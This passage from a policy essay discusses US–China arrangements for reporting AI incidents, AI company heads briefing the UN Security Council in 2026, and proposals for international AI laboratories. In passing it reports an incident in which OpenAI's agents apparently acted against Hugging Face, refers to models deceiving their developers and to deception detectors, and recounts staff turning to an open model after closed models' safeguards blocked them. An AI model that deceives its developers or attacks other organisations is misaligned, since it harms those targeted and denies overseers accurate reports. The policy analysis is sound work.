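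Bessent has said that developers are responsible for what their agents do. In a CNBC interview reported by the Hong Kong Economic Journal (2026), he blamed the Hugging Face incident on OpenAI's management, not the agents. But holding a company responsible afterwards does not ensure that it reports an incident in time, and a company that expects blame may prefer to investigate quietly before reporting it.

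Chinese regulators probably have an easier task. Since November 2025, network operators in China have had to report serious cybersecurity incidents, in many cases within four hours. These rules may not cover a model that deceives its developer, and they don't oblige the Chinese government to tell the US government what it learns.

Chinese commentators have noticed the gap too. In *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, wrote that the channel shouldn't remain a verbal promise and called on the two governments to settle which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share, and what to do if somebody fails to report. The account also quoted California state senator Jerry McNerney, who suggested that California could try cooperation first because Washington might be slow. California has the reporting law that Washington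 lacks, but a state can't conduct its own foreign policy.

The convention on early notification of nuclear accidents, which governments agreed after the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, is a good precedent for a duty to report AI incidents. It obliges a state to report accidents that could seriously affect other countries, including accidents at privately run facilities under its jurisdiction. National regulators make the operators report to them first. The United States and China could copy this arrangement fairly closely, though Congress would probably have to pass a law requiring American companies to report. The two governments would then tell each other about incidents, but their scientists would still need a separate agreement before they could investigate one together.

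### Chief executives at the Security Council

On 23 September 2026, while Xi was arriving in Washington, AI company heads Amodei and Altman told the UN Security Council that AI had become a threat to global security and asked governments to write shared rules. Roytburg reports that Amodei proposed starting with small agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Governments would then build ways to verify each other's commitments, and then a global alert system. Altman asked for fast, shared reporting of incidents and said that OpenAI had slowed its development before and would do so again.

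The other speakers wanted different things. Clement Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, told the council that safeguards on closed American models had blocked his staff's requests for help defending themselves against OpenAI's agents. The staff used an open Chinese model instead. Delangue thought concentrating control of AI in a few companies and countries was a bigger risk than powerful AI. Pakistan's delegation warned that safety measures must not become a way of denying technology to other countries.

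Amodei and Altman were diplomats only in a loose sense. The council can invite anyone it considers competent to brief it. Jack Clark, another co-founder of Anthropic, briefed it in 2023. Guests have no vote and can't bind their countries. It's also hard to credit the two executives with the US–China channel, since Bessent had announced the American proposal three days before they spoke.

Companies act more like parties to an agreement when they sign it. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the Paris Call alongside governments in November, and Comsat signed INTELSAT's operating agreement in the 1960s. An AI company could also sign a research contract directly with a Chinese university, as Control Data and other American firms did with the Soviet state committee for science. If export law allowed it, such a contract might give the Chinese side more than the White House could offer, because the people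 who signed it would control the detector.

But companies are awkward representatives of anyone else's interests. Roytburg points out that only a few well-funded companies could easily meet the testing and verification rules that Amodei and Altman want. Amodei has also written that a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger to the United States and the world, and Chinese officials would presumably remember that in any negotiation. The US–China talks may have the opposite weakness, since Lim and Kok describe private-sector involvement as a key missing element. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore they interviewed, expects companies on both sides to keep pressing for an advantage. Officials could include company scientists in the delegation, as they did with weapons scientists in the 1980s, and let them say which promises they could keep.

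### Building frontier AI together

Some writers would have states build frontier AI themselves, which would avoid the problem of binding companies to commitments. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes a single international laboratory to develop the most advanced AI. Member states would fund and protect it, share the benefits, and ban such work everywhere else.

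Supporters of international laboratories often cite CERN, the European centre for particle physics, which twelve states founded in 1954. Its convention rules out work for military purposes and requires it to make its results generally available. CERN could also make agreements with the Soviet Union, and in 1967 it agreed to supply equipment for a new accelerator at Serpukhov in return for its physicists taking part in experiments there. An AI laboratory of this kind would own its methods, so member states could decide to share a tool for detecting deception by AI models without a company's permission.

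Unlike the governments that founded CERN, those that adopted the MAGIC proposal would first have to stop OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and their Chinese competitors from developing their most advanced models, which requires far more power than making them join a study. They would also have to replace the companies' spending. Anthropic's computing bill alone is running at roughly ten times CERN's whole budget. The United States and China would have to let each other's scientists work inside the world's most capable AI laboratory, or find a way to share control of it without giving each other access.

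A smaller version could leave out the companies. Bucknall and colleagues discuss an international computing cluster for safety research, which several states would pay for and maintain together. They warn that a partner could misuse the computers to develop something harmful, so the members would need to monitor what everyone ran on them. The cluster's staff could test deception detectors on models that anyone can download and publish the results, though the findings might not hold for the newest closed models.
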